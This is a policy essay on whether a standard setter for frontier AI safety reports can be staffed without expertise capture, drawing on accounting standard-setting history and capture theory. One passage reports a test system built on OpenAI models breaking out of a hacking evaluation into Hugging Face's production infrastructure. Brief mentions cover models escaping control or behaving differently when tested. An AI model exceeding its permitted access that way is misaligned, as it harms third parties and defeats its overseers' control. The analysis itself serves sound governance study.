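# Expertise capture in staffing a standard setter for frontier AI safety reports

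## What a standard setter for frontier AI reports would decide

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They publish frontier safety reports (also called system cards, model cards or risk reports) that describe each new model's potentially dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. For some years developers wrote these reports however they liked. Some laws now require them, but no single body decides what a report must contain or how developers must measure what they report.

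A standard setter for frontier AI safety reports would need staff who understand frontier models. Most people with that understanding work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. This raises the worry of expertise capture, in which a body's decisions tilt toward the industry it regulates because its knowledge comes from that industry's people. Accounting standard setters have faced a similar difficulty for half a century, so their history is a good source of evidence.

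### Four jobs in accounting

When a US software company sells a three-year contract, a rule written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, determines how much of the price it may count as revenue this year. The company, which accountants call the preparer, applies the rule in drawing up its accounts. An audit firm checks the accounts against the rule. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may later review whether the firm did the audit properly. In this example, four separate organisations write the standard, prepare the report, check it and inspect the checker.

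Reformers set up the FASB in 1973, hoping to settle doubts about its predecessor's independence, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recognised it that December. The predecessor's members were volunteers who kept full-time jobs in private practice or industry, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 - present)*. The FASB had seven full-time members appointed by a parent foundation, but 18 of the 43 people who had served by mid-2012 came directly from public accounting firms. Its international counterpart, the London-based International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), has issued standards since 2001, and more than 140 jurisdictions require them for most listed companies.

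Both boards write rules for preparers. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to write rules for auditors and inspect their firms. The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, are known as the Big Four and audit most large companies.

In frontier AI, the developer is the preparer. Independent evaluators such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute do some of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to act as inspector. Legislatures, agencies and developers share the job of writing the standards, and they have left much of it undone.

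### Who requires the reports at the end of 2026

California moved first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,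 a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative sections are much looser. Under them, a company provides summaries, chooses its own method, and is encouraged but not required to match industry best practice.

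New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state opened a registration portal for developers in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The January print of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists what a report must summarise in almost the same words as California's law. It goes further than California's by letting a new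 office inside the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting or publication requirements. This would give a financial regulator a good part of a standard setter's power, and the regulator would have to find people who know what to ask a frontier developer for.

Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027 and also requires independent audits. Neither California nor New York required them when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the three states' laws in July. California has since adopted what its governor's office calls the nation's first standards for third-party AI audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). However, auditors check safety reports, and they still need a standard to check them against.

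In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up, sets out these duties in detail. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows the code complies with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists lighter paperwork and more legal certainty among the benefits. Signatories assess a model's systemic risks before they put it on the European market and report to the Commission's AI Office.

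None of this is settled. The federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that an executive order may lead to challenges against some of those rules. AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the developers would fund.

### How hard to look before reporting a low score

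Suppose a report gives a model's score on a set of hacking tasks as 20%. That score depends heavily on how the evaluators ran the test. They can allow the model one attempt or many, let it reason for a minute or an hour, give it tools, improve the instructions, or train it further on similar tasks. Evaluators call this work elicitation. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again will care about the 67% figure.

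Elicitation takes engineers and computing power in the weeks before a launch, when both are scarce, and a higher score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or wait. A developer would therefore prefer a rule that requires reasonable effort and leaves the rest to its own team. It can also reasonably argue that very heavy elicitation can show what a model would do for an attacker with a budget and skill that hardly anyone has. In a submission on a draft of the EU code, one industry respondent objected to giving outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing budget because this went far beyond current norms.

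A reader of the report cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators stopped early.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation, and match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The California statute and the New York bill contain nothing comparable.

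The term "state of the art" still leaves most of the work to do, because someone has to know what qualifies each quarter. A standard setter might require developers to disclose their effort (attempts, tools, computing budget). It might set a minimum, which would probably be out of date within months. Or it might tell evaluators to continue until extra effort stops raising the score. The last rule looks the most durable but is the hardest to write without experience. Its drafter must be able to tell whether a score has stopped rising because the model has reached its limit or because the team has run out of ideas, and people learn that mainly by running evaluations on frontier models.

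### Whether to cover models that only the company uses

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no public report, however capable it is. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's bill has the same arrangement, except that the state office must agree to any other schedule. The EU code calls for lighter evaluations during development but makes the full assessment compulsory only from market release.

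A similar problem has arisen in accounting. Enron kept debts in separate entities that stayed off its balance sheet, so investors could read the accounts closely and still miss what the company owed.

A developer's own testing has already caused harm. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during an evaluation of its hacking ability and used it to get inside the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the breach five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal deployment because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. Ziosi and twelve co-authors write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, that California will have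 to respond to AI that takes over AI research itself. That work would happen inside the company, perhaps well before any release.

Developers have reasons to keep unreleased models out of public reports. A report on one shows rivals how far ahead the developer is, and a company may train many versions that it never releases. Outside readers want to know about the most capable system now running, including what it can access and whether anything has gone wrong. A confidential summary can serve the state office, but a company in Hugging Face's position would not see it.

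If the standard setter sided with the reader, it would have to decide which experimental versions the rule covers, and some of them last only an afternoon. The trigger could be training computation, a test score, the number of employees with access, or the permissions the model holds: whether it can change production code, start training runs or reach the internet. Permissions seem most closely tied to the danger, since in the Hugging Face case the trouble came from what the system could reach. But to write that rule well, a drafter must know how developers run models internally, and few outsiders have seen this. A capable engineer from another field could learn it quickly enough if given the access that even an AI expert would need to avoid guessing.

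### How to state uncertainty

An evaluator gives a model 50 tasks and it solves ten, a score of 20%. The developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at a success rate of 25%. The score is below that threshold, but the sample is small enough that a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Even a model that solved none of the 50 tasks could have a true success rate of nearly 6%.

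Sampling error is also easier to handle than other sources of error. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, the tasks may be poor proxies for a real attack, and the model may behave differently when tested. Adding more tasks of the same kind will not fix these problems, and no standard formula expresses them as a range.

The American texts contain no rule on this. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. The code by Samwald and colleagues is stricter about one item, the developer's estimate of how soon its models will reach the next tier of risk. The developer must give its assumptions and uncertainties, and may express the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Taylor would similarly have federal agencies require sellers of AI systems to state what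 they checked, how they checked it, and within what uncertainty bounds.

A developer would probably prefer to give a verdict in words, such as "low risk", because readers who saw an interval straddling the developer's own threshold would ask why it released the model. Its lawyers might prefer a report so full of caveats that no sentence could mislead anyone. Neither helps a reader who needs to know how likely the true figure is to exceed the threshold, and how much of the answer rests on judgement.

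The FASB faced a modest version of this problem with lawsuits and other possible losses. A company must book a probable loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount, and must disclose a loss that is reasonably possible. The categories are blunt, but every preparer uses the same ones. A standard setter for AI could adopt a similar verbal scale, insist on numbers, or ask for numbers on sampling error and a written argument for everything else. Any competent statistician could draft the requirements for sampling error without having worked in AI. The requirements for the written argument are harder to draft, because the drafter has to know which weaknesses in an evaluation commonly change its result and which are routine.

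### Why the choice of staff matters

Each of these rules can be worded so that it sounds strict but requires little of a developer. "Reasonable elicitation effort" and "all deployed models" are examples. Someone drafting the rules has to notice the problem, and the people best able to notice it may have learned the subject at a developer, where the less demanding version was normal practice. The rule can therefore end up weak even if everyone acts in good faith.

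Preparers in accounting have long valued seats in standard setting. In 1996, after the FASB issued a statement on stock options, an association of finance executives put forward proposals for the foundation that appoints the board. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC saw them as an attempt to bring it under preparers' control. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt threatened to withdraw recognition unless most trustees represented the public interest, and the foundation's membership changed that July.

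Frontier AI has fewer experts, and they change jobs quickly. SB 53 relies on companies that "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", as Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers put it. According to the contributor notes in the Carnegie report, one writer has since gone to Anthropic, one adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives the developers' confidential summaries. These moves suggest how hard it would be to staff a standard setter with people who have no past or future at a developer, though they are not evidence that the report is biased. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI testing effort in 2023, recalls a small and excellent team that had neither the money nor the access to work inside the labs. Taylor objects to an industry-funded standards body because it would put "the measurement inside the institutions being measured",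 but a few paragraphs later suggests that the companies staff the government's public evaluations with their own engineers.

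## What expertise capture is and how it differs from other kinds of capture

Expertise capture occurs when a body's decisions favour an industry because the body gets its knowledge from that industry's people. It can happen without bribery or lobbying. Anyone who alleges it must show that the decisions favour the industry more than those of an equally competent body whose members learned the subject elsewhere, and that the difference comes from what the members know or take for granted rather than from anything the industry offered or threatened.

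Suppose a drafter spent four years at a developer whose evaluation team always had two weeks to test a model before launch. Two weeks now seems normal to the drafter, who writes it into the rule on elicitation. An equally able colleague from a government institute, used to six weeks, might have asked for six. This is capture only if two weeks is too short, in which case the rule is weak because of where its drafter learned the job.

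Most research on capture concerns other routes to the same outcome, and they call for different remedies.

### Other ways an industry gets the rules it wants

The best-known account of capture is Stigler's economic one. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry generally obtains regulation for its own benefit. It gives political parties votes and resources in exchange for things only the state can supply, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. His main example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser in states where the railroads' average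 haul was longer, since trucks competed less effectively over long distances.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now closely identified with it. Officials in Stigler's account respond to incentives, so the remedy is to alter the political support for a commission and reward its members on some basis other than their services to the industry. Those changes would not affect the drafter who thinks two weeks is normal.

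A second body of work looks at how officials form their beliefs. US bank regulators often sided with banks before 2008, and many seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets served the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, explains this by arguing that people more readily adopt the views of those they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but effectively at random, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. During the visit, an employee of the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had taken the employee for one of the visitors.

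Cultural capture can affect an official who has never worked in the industry and understands little of it. Kwak expects it to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, because people then rely on their trust in the speaker. More knowledge should therefore help against cultural capture, but getting that knowledge from the industry is how expertise capture happens. A former lab researcher may bring both problems, through friendships at the lab and habits of measurement learned there.

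The volume of submissions can have a similar effect. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, with no legal limit on how much anyone may send. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this rewards whoever can afford to keep sending technical material. Public interest groups run out of time and money and drop out, which leaves the agency hearing only from an industry that can also threaten to sue. Wagner's main examples are pollution rules. This kind of capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and nobody set out to overwhelm them. Wagner would limit what participants may submit, but expertise capture can occur without any submissions, because the staff already hold the industry's assumptions.

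Finally, a regulator may depend on the industry's data. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model of an agency that can learn about its field only by monitoring how a firm regulates itself. In the model, the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less work into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A developer in that position might run fewer dangerous-capability tests if it expected each new test to become a requirement. The firm's advantage in this model comes from holding the information, so it would exist even if nobody at the agency had ever worked for the firm.

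### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture are common and proof is rare. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, they ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to overturn
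- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Neither a motive nor a company's gain from a rule is enough to show capture. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Carpenter and Moss reply that this is one interested observer's prediction and does not establish what the commission went on to do. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not allowed any new trunk airline since 1938, probably comes closest to passing their test. Even there, they find the evidence of the industry's intent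 and action incomplete.

The accounting history above includes a near miss of this kind. If the SEC read the finance executives' 1996 proposals correctly, they show the intent, but Levitt blocked them, so there was no policy shift to explain.

Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to bring it about. This standard is hard to meet, as Kwak has acknowledged. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the difficult part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify in data.

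Expertise capture requires no intent, so much of it would fail the Carpenter and Moss test. The accusation is milder than theirs because it claims only that the drafters' training made a rule weaker than it should be. The other two parts of the test, an account of the public interest and evidence of a shift away from it, still apply. For frontier safety reports, a workable account of the public interest might be that a reader should be able to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a short test. Showing a shift is harder, because a new standard setter has no earlier rules to shift from. The comparison would have to be with a rule that equally competent people from elsewhere wrote for the same purpose.

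### Two accounts of the revolving door

Expertise capture concerns where officials come from, whereas much of the research on the revolving door concerns where they go next. The "rent seeking" account in that research predicts that officials will go easy on the industry to please future employers. The "human capital" account predicts that they will be tougher, because rigorous work builds and displays the skills that make them worth hiring.

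deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested both on trial lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division. According to the abstract of *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, a version of the same study, they traced the careers of 336 lawyers across 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. The overall pattern fits the human capital account, with some evidence of rent seeking. The wider literature is similarly awkward for anyone who assumes the worst. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, reports that a growing number of studies find either no conclusive capture effect or more aggressive regulation.

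This probably does not carry over very far to a standard setter for AI. The SEC lawyers' prospective employers were private law firms, and a firm that defends companies against the SEC can benefit from a tough SEC. Someone who writes rules for frontier safety reports may hope to work for a developer, which would bear the cost of a strict rule for years. The developer might still want to hire a person who had shown skill in evaluation, but it has less reason to reward that person for having made its own reports more expensive.

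*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) finds that SEC staff work collaboratively and that their work goes through several levels of review, which leaves an individual little room to do favours. The risk it identifies lies with the leaders who set the agenda and shape discussion of the agency's purpose. Nearly all of a standard setter's work is of this kind. For example, whether its rules cover internal models is an agenda decision, and if they are left out, later review of the drafting would not put them back.

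Both accounts are about incentives and leave out what people take with them when they change jobs. In the KPMG case, staff leaving the PCAOB took confidential inspection plans to the audit firm. In expertise capture, people who join the standard setter from the industry bring a sense of what good practice looks like.

### Three cases that test the definition

A former lab researcher writing a strict rule is not expertise capture. The definition concerns decisions, and a person's employment history is at most a reason to examine those decisions closely. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, lists the former OpenAI and DeepMind staff at leading independent evaluators as part of a case that these organisations are not really independent. One commenter replied that expertise is rare and that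 critics should point to specific decisions. The commenter is right about this, but the essayist also has a fair argument about the organisation as a whole, which is that evaluators and developers who share a culture will tend to test for the same things and miss the same things.

A strict rule can therefore mislead if it is strict only about what its author knows. A researcher from a company that evaluated only models bound for release might write demanding elicitation requirements but never think of models used only inside a company. Strict rules can also serve the kind of capture Stigler described, if only large developers can afford to comply.

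A board with no former lab staff may set standards that are just as weak if it can use only the data that developers choose to provide. Because the cause is dependence on data, the remedy is a legal right to information, and replacing the board's members would not help. The ControlAI adviser describes this kind of dependence among evaluators. Developers decided whether evaluators got access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and unnamed insiders said that public criticism would lead to loss of access. The insiders are anonymous and the adviser opposes the whole evaluation effort, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

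The distinction is less clear when the board needs help interpreting what it receives. If developers hand over raw test logs and their own engineers explain which failures matter, the board is getting its knowledge from industry staff, which is expertise capture even if the board has hired none of them.

A profession can sincerely agree with its largest employers. Suppose most people who evaluate frontier models believe, as the big developers do, that a short written verdict is more informative to readers than a range of numbers. The developers may have taught their staff this view, or both groups may have learned it from experience because it is true. Carpenter and Moss would see no capture here unless companies had deliberately spread a belief that harms the public. Under the broader definition of expertise capture, the answer depends on whether equally skilled people who trained elsewhere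 would agree.

In a field where almost everyone trained at the same few companies, there may be no such people to ask. If so, the claim can't be tested for now, and the agreement neither proves capture nor independently confirms that the developers are right. The best substitute is probably to test the belief directly. Researchers could give some outside readers the results in one form and others the same results in the other form, then see which group judges the risk better.

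### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. A panel has to decide how many weeks of elicitation a standard should require, and it adopts the average of its members' estimates. If there is a right answer, and the members are alike, the panel's expected squared error is:

error = bias² + variance × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Bias is how far the members lean in one direction on average. Variance is the square of the spread in their individual estimates, n is the number of members, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake. Adding members shrinks only the last term, (1 − ρ)/n, so it doesn't reduce bias or correct a mistake that everyone shares.

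Suppose insiders ask for two weeks too few on average, and their requests vary independently around that average with a spread of one week. Outsiders are unbiased on average, but they know less, and their requests have a spread of three weeks.

| Panel | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| One outsider | 0 + 9 | 9 |
| Four insiders | 4 + 1/4 | 4.25 |
| Four outsiders, independent errors | 0 + 9/4 | 2.25 |
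| Four outsiders, ρ = 0.5 | 0 + 9 × (0.5 + 0.5/4) | 5.63 |

On these numbers, a body with one seat to fill should choose the insider despite their bias. With four seats, outsiders do better than insiders because their mistakes largely cancel out, while the insiders' bias does not. This advantage depends on the outsiders' errors being mostly independent, and it disappears once the correlation between them passes about 0.3. Outsiders who all learned the subject from the same published papers may share a blind spot. At a correlation of 0.5, they do worse than the insiders, and recruiting more of them would not fix this because their error never falls below 4.5, however large the panel.

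A panel of two insiders and two outsiders does better than four insiders. The lean halves to one week. The total error is about 2.8, even if the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, provided they are unrelated to the insiders' errors.

The most doubtful assumption is that outsiders are unbiased. Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model regulators who cannot follow a bank's more complex arguments but approve them anyway, because admitting this would damage their reputation. Outsiders who behaved like that would also be biased toward the industry, and their judgments would still vary more than insiders'. Real panels also argue before they decide. If the outsiders defer to the one colleague who has run these tests, that colleague in effect decides alone, and the decision reflects that colleague's full bias.

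### The staffing argument

These considerations can be put together into an argument that no standard setter for frontier AI can be both informed and independent:

1. Sound standards for frontier safety reports need working knowledge of frontier evaluation.
2. Nearly everyone who has that knowledge is tied to a developer.
3. Such ties tilt standards toward developers.
4. No staffing rule removes the tilt and keeps the knowledge.

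Therefore the body will be either captured or ignorant.

Drafting a rule on when to stop elicitation clearly requires more working knowledge than drafting one on sampling error. An experiment could largely settle whether the elicitation rule needs drafters with frontier experience. People without that experience and former lab staff would write separate drafts, and practised evaluators would look for ways to follow the wording of each while testing a model weakly. If they found no more loopholes in the drafts by people without frontier experience, that experience would not be necessary for writing that rule.

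A head count would show whether there are enough experts without ties to a developer to staff a standard setter. There could be enough even if nearly every expert has such ties, because a board like the FASB's has only a few seats. A few dozen people could fill the board and its senior staff if they had run serious evaluations of frontier models, had no ties to a developer and were willing to serve.

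The staffing argument depends on what counts as a tie to a developer. Current employment and shares plainly count. The usual account also includes a job that ended five years ago and a need for access to models. A wider definition makes it easier to show that nearly everyone is tied, but harder to believe that every tie biases a standard. Anyone who makes the argument has to use the same definition for both claims.

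The claim that drafters' ties to developers tilt standards would fail if tied and untied drafters of equal skill wrote equally demanding rules, above all on questions where the developers' interest is obvious, such as internal models. Studies of how FASB members from audit firms behaved on the board come closest to a direct test. The evidence from SEC enforcement counts against any simple version of the claim, though it concerns lawsuits rather than standard setting. Experience with industrial standards also counts against it. Firms that make or buy a product are usually the main participants in setting its standards, technical experts do the drafting, and non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). Yet the standard sizes for freight containers have been a great success. Shippers find out quickly if a container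 does not fit, however, while a reader of a safety report may never learn that the test behind it was too short.

**The claim that no staffing rule can help** is the boldest of the four. One good example of a body whose decisions tilted less, and whose standards were no worse, after it changed how it recruited would refute it. The mixed panel above shows that such a rule is possible in principle. There is also some encouragement from practice, since the case studies that Carpenter and Moss collected, mostly of American agencies, found that industry influence was limited, partly by checks inside the agencies.

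Even if all four premises are true, "captured" covers a wide range of outcomes. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. A standard setter full of former lab staff might never require enough elicitation, but if it made every developer disclose the attempts, tools and computing budget behind each score, readers would still learn more than California's law now entitles them to.

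## Audit firm alumni on accounting standards boards and the standards they write

Premise 3 of the staffing argument is that drafters' ties to developers bias standards in developers' favor. Former audit firm partners have sat on the FASB since it was founded, so researchers can look for a similar bias in accounting by comparing who was on the board with what it proposed. But a correlation could have several causes. Members may keep assumptions from their old jobs. The trustees who appoint them may pick people who already hold certain views. Or the firms may lobby well, whoever is on the board.

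### Cutting ties with the old employer

The Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's predecessor, was part-time, so an audit firm partner could vote on a rule while still advising a client whose profits depended on it.

FASB members serve full-time and may serve up to two five-year terms. FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) describe policies that restrict what members may owe their former employers and clients, or be owed by them. Such a policy has to deal with, for example, a retired partner's pension that depends on the firm's future profits. The policies also restrict arrangements or understandings about a member's next job.

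Lugo writes in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists in the 2026 search for a new FASB chair might have to list everything they owned and sell shares in individual companies before their first day. Lugo considers this closer to the PCAOB's approach than to Congress's.

The IASB is less prescriptive about investments and mostly relies on members to disclose conflicts and step aside. But its parent foundation's constitution requires full-time members to leave their employers, and it forbids secondments and any right to return. It also asks for a mix of backgrounds, including auditing, preparing accounts and using them. The chair need not be an auditor. *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the next chair would be Sam Woods, who had run bank supervision at the Bank of England.

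These rules all deal with money, loyalty and job prospects, but a member who has ended all ties with their former firm still has the same idea of what a normal audit looks like.

### Who holds the seats

All but one of the FASB's chairs up to mid-2012 came directly from audit firms, according to the SEC Historical Society. That probably matters more than the firms' share of all seats (18 of the first 43 members), because under the 2011 rules the chair sets the agenda and hires the staff, after consulting colleagues and under the trustees' oversight. Cox and Thomas, in their work on the SEC, saw the main risk of capture in this kind of agenda-setting role.

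At the end of 2026, at least three of the FASB's seven members are former Big Four partners: Richard Jones, the chair, from EY; Hillary Salo, the vice chair, from KPMG; and Susan Cosper, from PwC. Of the three, only Jones went straight from a firm to the board. Salo started as a FASB assistant in 2003, became a KPMG partner, held a fellowship at the SEC, returned to the FASB as technical director in 2020 and will take over as chair in July 2027 (Bramwell 2026, *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair*). Cosper also served as technical director before joining the board, according to SIFMA's *Susan M. Cosper*.

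The move from audit firm to standards board can also be quick. SIFMA's *James L. Kroeker* describes how Kroeker left his post as SEC chief accountant in 2012, joined Deloitte in January 2013 and became the FASB's vice chair that September.

| Person | Post before joining the board | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Jones | EY | More than 30 years at the firm |
| Hillary Salo | FASB staff | KPMG partner |
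| Susan Cosper | FASB staff | PwC partner |
| James Kroeker | Deloitte, for eight months | SEC chief accountant |
| Brent Woodford (from July 2027) | Disney | Finance jobs at other companies, public accounting |

Counting audit firm alumni by their last job misses Salo and Cosper and includes Kroeker. The best-known study of members' backgrounds uses this method, so its "former auditor" category is less precise than it sounds.

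The trustees also consider background when they appoint members. Their notice for the seat that Salo will vacate asks for experience as a senior partner in a global or national accounting firm. For another seat they wanted a preparer, and in November 2026 they chose Woodford, a Disney finance executive. The trustees' chair praised his "firsthand perspective as a preparer" (Umesh, 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). Another appointee, the accounting professor Catherine Shakespeare, was due to join in July 2026 (Auditor Liability Bulletin, 2025, *Financial Accounting Foundation Appoints New FASB Member*). The trustees evidently think that a member's background affects what the member contributes, and they try to balance the backgrounds on the board.

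### Fellows and part-time advisers

The board's staff do much of the research and drafting, and some of them are practice fellows, managers from audit firms who join for a fixed term. A fellow who expects to return to the firm has the kind of understanding about future employment that the 2011 rules restrict for board members, but the rules contain no such restriction for staff. Fellows are presumably recruited for their recent experience, but they also bring their firm's view of accounting problems.

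A roster from about 2016 by the FAF, the FASB's parent foundation, lists a practice fellow as coordinator of the Emerging Issues Task Force, which helps the board with narrower accounting questions. One of the task force's members was a serving PwC partner, so the old part-time arrangement continued there.

The task force has had some effect on the FASB's standards. Thomson Reuters reports that critics of the board, including investor advocates and a former SEC chief accountant, complained about 111 updates to the standards between mid-2013 and mid-2020. By their count, almost a third were simplifications, corrections, delays and similar changes, and another 22% were narrow changes that the task force had recommended to meet preparers' concerns. Two former FASB chairs disputed the critics' claim that investors lack representation. The count doesn't show that the fellows or partners caused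 any of these changes, and a narrow change may be a good one. But a study of how board members vote on major standards would mostly miss such small changes.

### The Senate staff's accusation

Critics accused audit firms of controlling the FASB soon after it was created. *The Accounting Establishment*, a 1976 report by the staff of a Senate subcommittee led by Lee Metcalf, argued that the eight largest firms dominated the accountants' professional institute and, through it, the foundation that appointed the FASB's members. The staff wanted the federal government to set accounting standards instead. The firms and the institute rejected the accusation, and the subcommittee's own report the following year left standard setting to the private sector.

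The rules on voting changed at about the same time. The FASB had originally needed five of its seven votes to pass a standard, and in 1977 the requirement fell to four, according to the SEC Historical Society. Under the old rule, three members could block anything. With roughly three former auditors on the board at a time, they had a veto if they voted together, and the new rule took it away. (The foundation later changed the voting rule twice more.)

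The Senate staff described a chain of influence from the firms to the board. That is a reason for suspicion, but it is little evidence of whether different people would have written different standards. Researchers did not begin testing this until much later.

### Backgrounds and the content of proposed standards

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million and the borrower is paying on time, but a buyer would currently pay only $80 million for the loan. The bank can record the loan at $100 million, which anyone can verify from the contract, or at its "fair value" of $80 million, which gives investors a better idea of what the bank could raise by selling it. If nobody has sold a similar loan lately, the bank has to estimate the fair value. Accountants say that the first method is more reliable and the second more relevant, and standard setters often have to give up some reliability to get more relevance,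 or the reverse.

Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, asked whether board members' backgrounds predict the FASB's decisions. They collected 149 draft standards issued between 1973 and 2007 and the biographies of all 39 board members from that period. They also included the period's 41 SEC commissioners, since the SEC oversees the FASB.

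To judge the drafts without relying on their own opinions, they used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They scored each letter by how early it raised the concern that a draft would make accounts less reliable:

score = 1 − (position of the first mention ÷ total words in the letter)

A 1,000-word letter that raises the concern at word 100 scores 0.9, and one that never raises it scores 0. They scored mentions of greater relevance in the same way, then regressed the scores on the average characteristics of the members and commissioners in office when each draft came out.

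The clearest result is that boards with more members from investment banking or investment management proposed standards that the audit firms described as less reliable and more relevant. An increase of one standard deviation in these members' share of the board went with a rise of about 0.05 in the score for reduced reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation across letters. The rise is 74% of the average score, but only because that average is low, at 0.07. For relevance, the rise is 73% of an average of 0.04.

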